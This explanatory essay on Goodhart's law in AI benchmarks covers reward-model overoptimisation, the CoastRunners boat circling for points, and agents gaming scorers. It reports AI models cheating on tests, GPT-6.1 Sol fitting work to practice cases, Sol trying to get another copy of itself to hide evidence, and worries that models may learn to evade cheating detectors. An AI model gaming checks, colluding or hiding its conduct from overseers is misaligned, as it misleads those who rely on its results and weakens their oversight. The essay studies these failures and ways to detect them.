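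V stands for variance, a measure of how widely values are spread. The formula assumes that ability and error are independent and that both follow a bell curve. If their variances are equal, the fraction is one half. In that case, if an agent scores 3 units above average, where a unit is the standard deviation of ability, its expected ability is 1.5 units above average. The other 1.5 units are expected luck, which probably won't recur on a new test.

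Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of luck. If the agent's average over four independent runs is 3 units above the mean, the error's variance is a quarter of what it is for a single run, and the expected ability rises to 2.4 units above the mean. But extra runs do not help if the games happen to suit the agent.

Counting only a model's best runs can also make it look better than it usually is. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models eight times on each of 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with an average of 54.6%, which would rise to 68.3% if only its best run on each task counted. The designs from those runs were that good, but a customer who runs the model once should expect something closer to the average. The same problem affected the Schema harness, whose developers reran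 the games it had done badly on and kept the better scores.

When the winning agent's score was partly luck, that agent typically does worse on a fresh test, while the other agents, on average, do about as well as before. Reporting the fresh result corrects the problem, but using it to choose another winner lets luck inflate the winning score again. New games cost money, so a designer can't keep making fresh tests indefinitely.

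Evaluators can also use the formula to lower the winner's score by the expected amount of luck, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this form probably the easiest to beat. But the correction requires knowing how large the errors usually are, and it cannot identify which of two agents with equal scores was lucky.

Under the bell-curve assumptions, an agent with a higher score has a higher expected ability, so choosing by score is sensible. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that score and ability can even be negatively correlated among the highest scores if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme ability. For example, if five agents out of a thousand run into a bug that gives them a million points, they will take the top five places however badly they play.

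### Pushing a score too far

A proxy that works well over the range where people have checked it may fail outside that range, as in the ARC-AGI-3 preview contest. ARC Prize charted human play over the first 600 actions of each game, although some people needed more. For someone playing at that pace, completing a level is good evidence of understanding it. The winner, StochasticGoose, needed thousands of actions per level, so its completed levels were much weaker evidence of understanding. Some agents repeated actions for so long that their recordings grew to tens of gigabytes, and ARC Prize decided to add limits.

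Gao and colleagues measured this kind of failure in language models. Developers often train a model to give answers that people prefer. Collecting human judgments is expensive, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would choose, and use its score as a proxy for human preference.

The researchers needed a measure of true quality that they could use thousands of times to check how far the proxy could be trusted, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices. A language model then wrote n answers to a question, a small reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the large model scored that answer. Increasing n selects more strongly for answers that the proxy scores highly.

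True quality first rose and then fell. It followed the curve

true quality = d(a − bd),

where zero is the average quality of the answers before any selection. The number d measures how far optimisation has gone. More exactly, it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones. When the best of n answers is chosen, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant a sets how quickly quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's failures pull it down. Quality peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at d = a/b.

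With a = 1, two values of b give these results:

| d | Number of answers to choose from | True quality if b = 0.1 | True quality if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| 3.16 | about 60,000 | 2.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.50 | 0 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 | −10 |

If b = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10, where the selected answers are no better than an unselected one despite very high proxy scores. The last two rows only illustrate the formula, since nobody can generate that many answers. The largest experiment used 60,000. Gao and colleagues had worked out the curve from experiments with at most 1,000 answers, and it successfully predicted the results at 60,000.

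Luck alone cannot explain the fall, because expected quality keeps rising with the proxy score under the bell-curve assumptions. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to how the proxy scores unusual answers. For example, if longer answers were better in all of a reward model's training examples, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more training data also reduced the problem.

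Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with reinforcement learning, where the curve was d(a − b log d). Later work has confirmed the general pattern more firmly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in newer methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted well when GPT-4 judged the answers, but a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had used for choosing the best of n, fitted about equally well.

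The 2022 study left open how much optimisation is safe for a given amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain grows roughly with d or the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Beyond the point where the two are about equal, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks a decline. Extra data moves that point only slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the attainable gain by about 41%.

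The experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted the results closely. Like the original study, they used a large model in place of human judges. Neither study measured the further errors that arise when people's choices don't reflect what they want.

The engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench* show a related problem in software. Agents could test their work on some provided cases before a separate program scored it on hidden ones. Scores averaged 18 points higher on the provided cases. Part of this gap was deliberate, because the practice data in two tasks came from different machines or regions. Without those tasks, the gap was still 12 points.

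Some agents fitted their work to the cases they were given. GPT-6.1 Sol had to make MicroPython, a compact version of Python, run faster, but it sped up the practice programs instead of the software that runs them. In another task, Google's Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt two mechanical parts perfectly from the provided drawings but scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two similar hidden parts.

This form usually appears as a widening gap between the score developers are trying to raise and the score on a fresh test. Developers can stop optimising when the fresh score levels off, or cap the score so that extreme values add nothing, as RHAE does for very low action counts. However, someone has to set the cap before knowing where the score stops reflecting ability, and the cap also hides any real improvement above it.

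A fresh test helps only if it covers conditions that the practice cases leave out. In *OWE-Bench*, the gap between practice and test scores averaged 10.6 points when both sets of cases were of the same kind and 23.8 when they differed by design. Checking more against familiar cases does not replace such a test. Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour on two tasks and told some of them to check every change against the provided cases. Those agents left their work unchanged more often than the others, but scored no better.

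### Winning points without finishing the race

The standard example of a broken causal link comes from OpenAI's experiments with *Universe*. In the game *CoastRunners*, players race boats around a course and earn points by hitting targets along it. OpenAI assumed the points would reflect progress towards the finish, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play a boat racing game. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. It never finished the race, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

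Suppose a lap in a boat race takes two minutes and passes 30 targets worth 10 points each, for a total of 300. A boat that instead circles past three targets every ten seconds earns 360 points in the same time without finishing the lap.

Points were probably a reasonable guide to progress for people trying to win the race, because moving along the course brought them to more targets. The agent found a way to hit targets without making progress. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of failure to a teacher changing a pupil's grade, which raises the measure without changing what the pupil knows.

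Their other classroom example is closer to training on lookalike games. Suppose pupils who do well on one test usually do well on another, and a teacher then trains the class in general test-taking. Scores on both tests may improve, but a pupil's score on one may become a poorer guide to their score on the other. Likewise, an agent's high score after practice on similar games may be a poorer guide to its ability elsewhere, even if the practice taught it something real.

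Circling was the better strategy given the points on offer, so a more capable learner would have been more likely to find it. DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping helps agents that are just starting to learn, because they may never reach the finish by chance, but it can also change which strategy is best.

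One kind of shaping avoids this by giving points for moving forward along the course and taking away the same number for moving back, so a boat that returns to its starting place gains nothing. But this requires a reliable measure of progress, which many games do not provide, and agents can exploit a poor one in the same way.

The problem in *CoastRunners* was obvious because points rose while the boat failed to finish. A designer can look for such cases by recording several independent measures, such as points, laps completed and finishing place. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) applies this idea in a set of small game worlds, where the agent receives a visible reward but the designers judge it by a separate measure of performance. In the worlds designed to make the two differ, two standard learning agents became quite good at earning the visible reward but did poorly on the separate measure.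 This was unsurprising, since neither agent had a way to handle the difference.

Measures separate from the reward help most while nobody trains agents on them. A designer who has a better measure will be tempted to use it as the new reward, but would then need another measure to check the result.

Watching a replay is a very good way to spot that a boat is on fire and going round in circles. Engineering runs in which agents process hundreds of millions of tokens are much harder to review. The reviewer also has to recognise the failure. OpenAI thought a little human feedback might have stopped the boat, but Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't.

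OpenAI also suggested letting an agent infer a new game's goal from many similar games. Most racing games, for example, reward finishing first. It warned that an agent trained on games where the penalty for leaving the road is small may wrongly treat it as minor in a setting where the consequences are more serious.

### Gaming the scorer

The *CoastRunners* agent earned its points within the game, but an agent that can write and run code may also be able to interfere with the test itself or find the expected answers. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial form covers such cases, in which somebody with different aims responds to the measure. They illustrate it with a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed cobras. Training that rewards high scores may be enough to produce similar behavior in an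 AI system, even if the system has no wish to deceive.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, encountered the problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It uses software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test or used a method that the task ruled out. The estimate depended enormously on how METR treated these attempts:

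| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This fairly measures what the model achieved within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding them removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model.

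METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. METR also said that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate partly reflects the test conditions. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR said this did not change its conclusions.

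Many benchmarks are open to errors of this kind. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether an agent can complete a task only if it has the intended ability, whether the scorer correctly recognises success, and whether the benchmark's developers report its weaknesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks assessed, seven had problems with the tasks, seven had problems with the scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting.

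Benchmark errors have made agents look both better and worse than they were. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a group of airline tasks. The tasks it passed were deliberately impossible, and the scorer accepted an unchanged database as a correct result. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 browser tasks examined no longer worked because websites had changed, which lowered an agent's score.

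More recent audits have found that such problems are still common but that designers can often repair them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks. They repaired four of the benchmarks, which had sound basic designs, and cut the share of tasks open to gaming from nearly all to under 10%. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes weaknesses in all four agent benchmarks its developers used. The developers repaired the tests, reviewed their two models' runs and found no significant cheating.

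The most reliable protection against gaming is to keep the scorer out of the agent's reach. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the agent has no access to the test data. A second agent computes the score with standard software, and a third checks the record of each run for signs of gaming. The researchers compared the third agent's judgments with human judgments.

Cole and colleagues also scored each agent's work in a separate environment with a clean copy of the checking code. AI reviewers read all 2,912 runs, and people checked every case included in the count. They found attempts to exploit the test in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Tampering with the scorer never raised a score. Eight of the 38 runs received some credit for other reasons, and the researchers set those runs' scores to zero, which didn't change any model's rank.

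A very high score with little sign of work on the task is a good reason to read the record of the run. But reviewers may miss a kind of cheating they have never seen, and a clean record is harder to interpret as models improve. METR warned that if a later model showed far less bad behaviour, it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported that, in one incident, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

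For the same reason, developers should be careful about training a model on the results of a cheating detector. Those results are also a proxy, and a model might raise its score by hiding its cheating better. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI did not train against Sol's private reasoning, since this reduced the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions there.

### When an imperfect target still works

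Scores can still be useful to developers. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, accepts that measures help in understanding systems and motivating people, but objects to using them naively. In the post that included the *CoastRunners* example, OpenAI wrote of using imperfect proxies, "Often this works well". In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose before it fell.

*OWE-Bench* offers some of the best evidence for this reply. Scores on the provided cases overstated the quality of the agents' work, but they ranked the 14 models in nearly the same order as scores on the hidden cases did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Among attempts by the same model, picking the one with the best score on the provided cases raised the hidden score by an average of 6.4 points over a random choice, about half the gain from a perfect choice. This method helped on 20 of the 21 tasks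 where the comparison was possible.

A proxy can therefore overstate every agent's ability and still help developers improve it. This is likely when the proxy's errors are moderate, agents stay within the range where someone has checked it, doing the task is the easiest way to score, and agents cannot access the scorer. Developers rarely know in advance that all these conditions hold. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a proxy is completely safe to optimise only under a very restrictive condition, roughly that it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true goal. In practice, developers can keep training on an imperfect score as long as results on fresh and suitably different tests keep improving.

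The gap between visible and hidden scores varies greatly from task to task. On the *OWE-Bench* task of designing concrete buildings, the practice cases resembled the hidden ones, and the visible scores were at most 3.1 points higher than the hidden scores. On a task of detecting faulty bearings in machines the agents had no data from, every submission scored perfectly on the practice data, but hidden scores were about 70 points lower. Further work on the visible score could not have improved the fault detectors, because that score was already perfect. The developers of such a system would need data from other machines.
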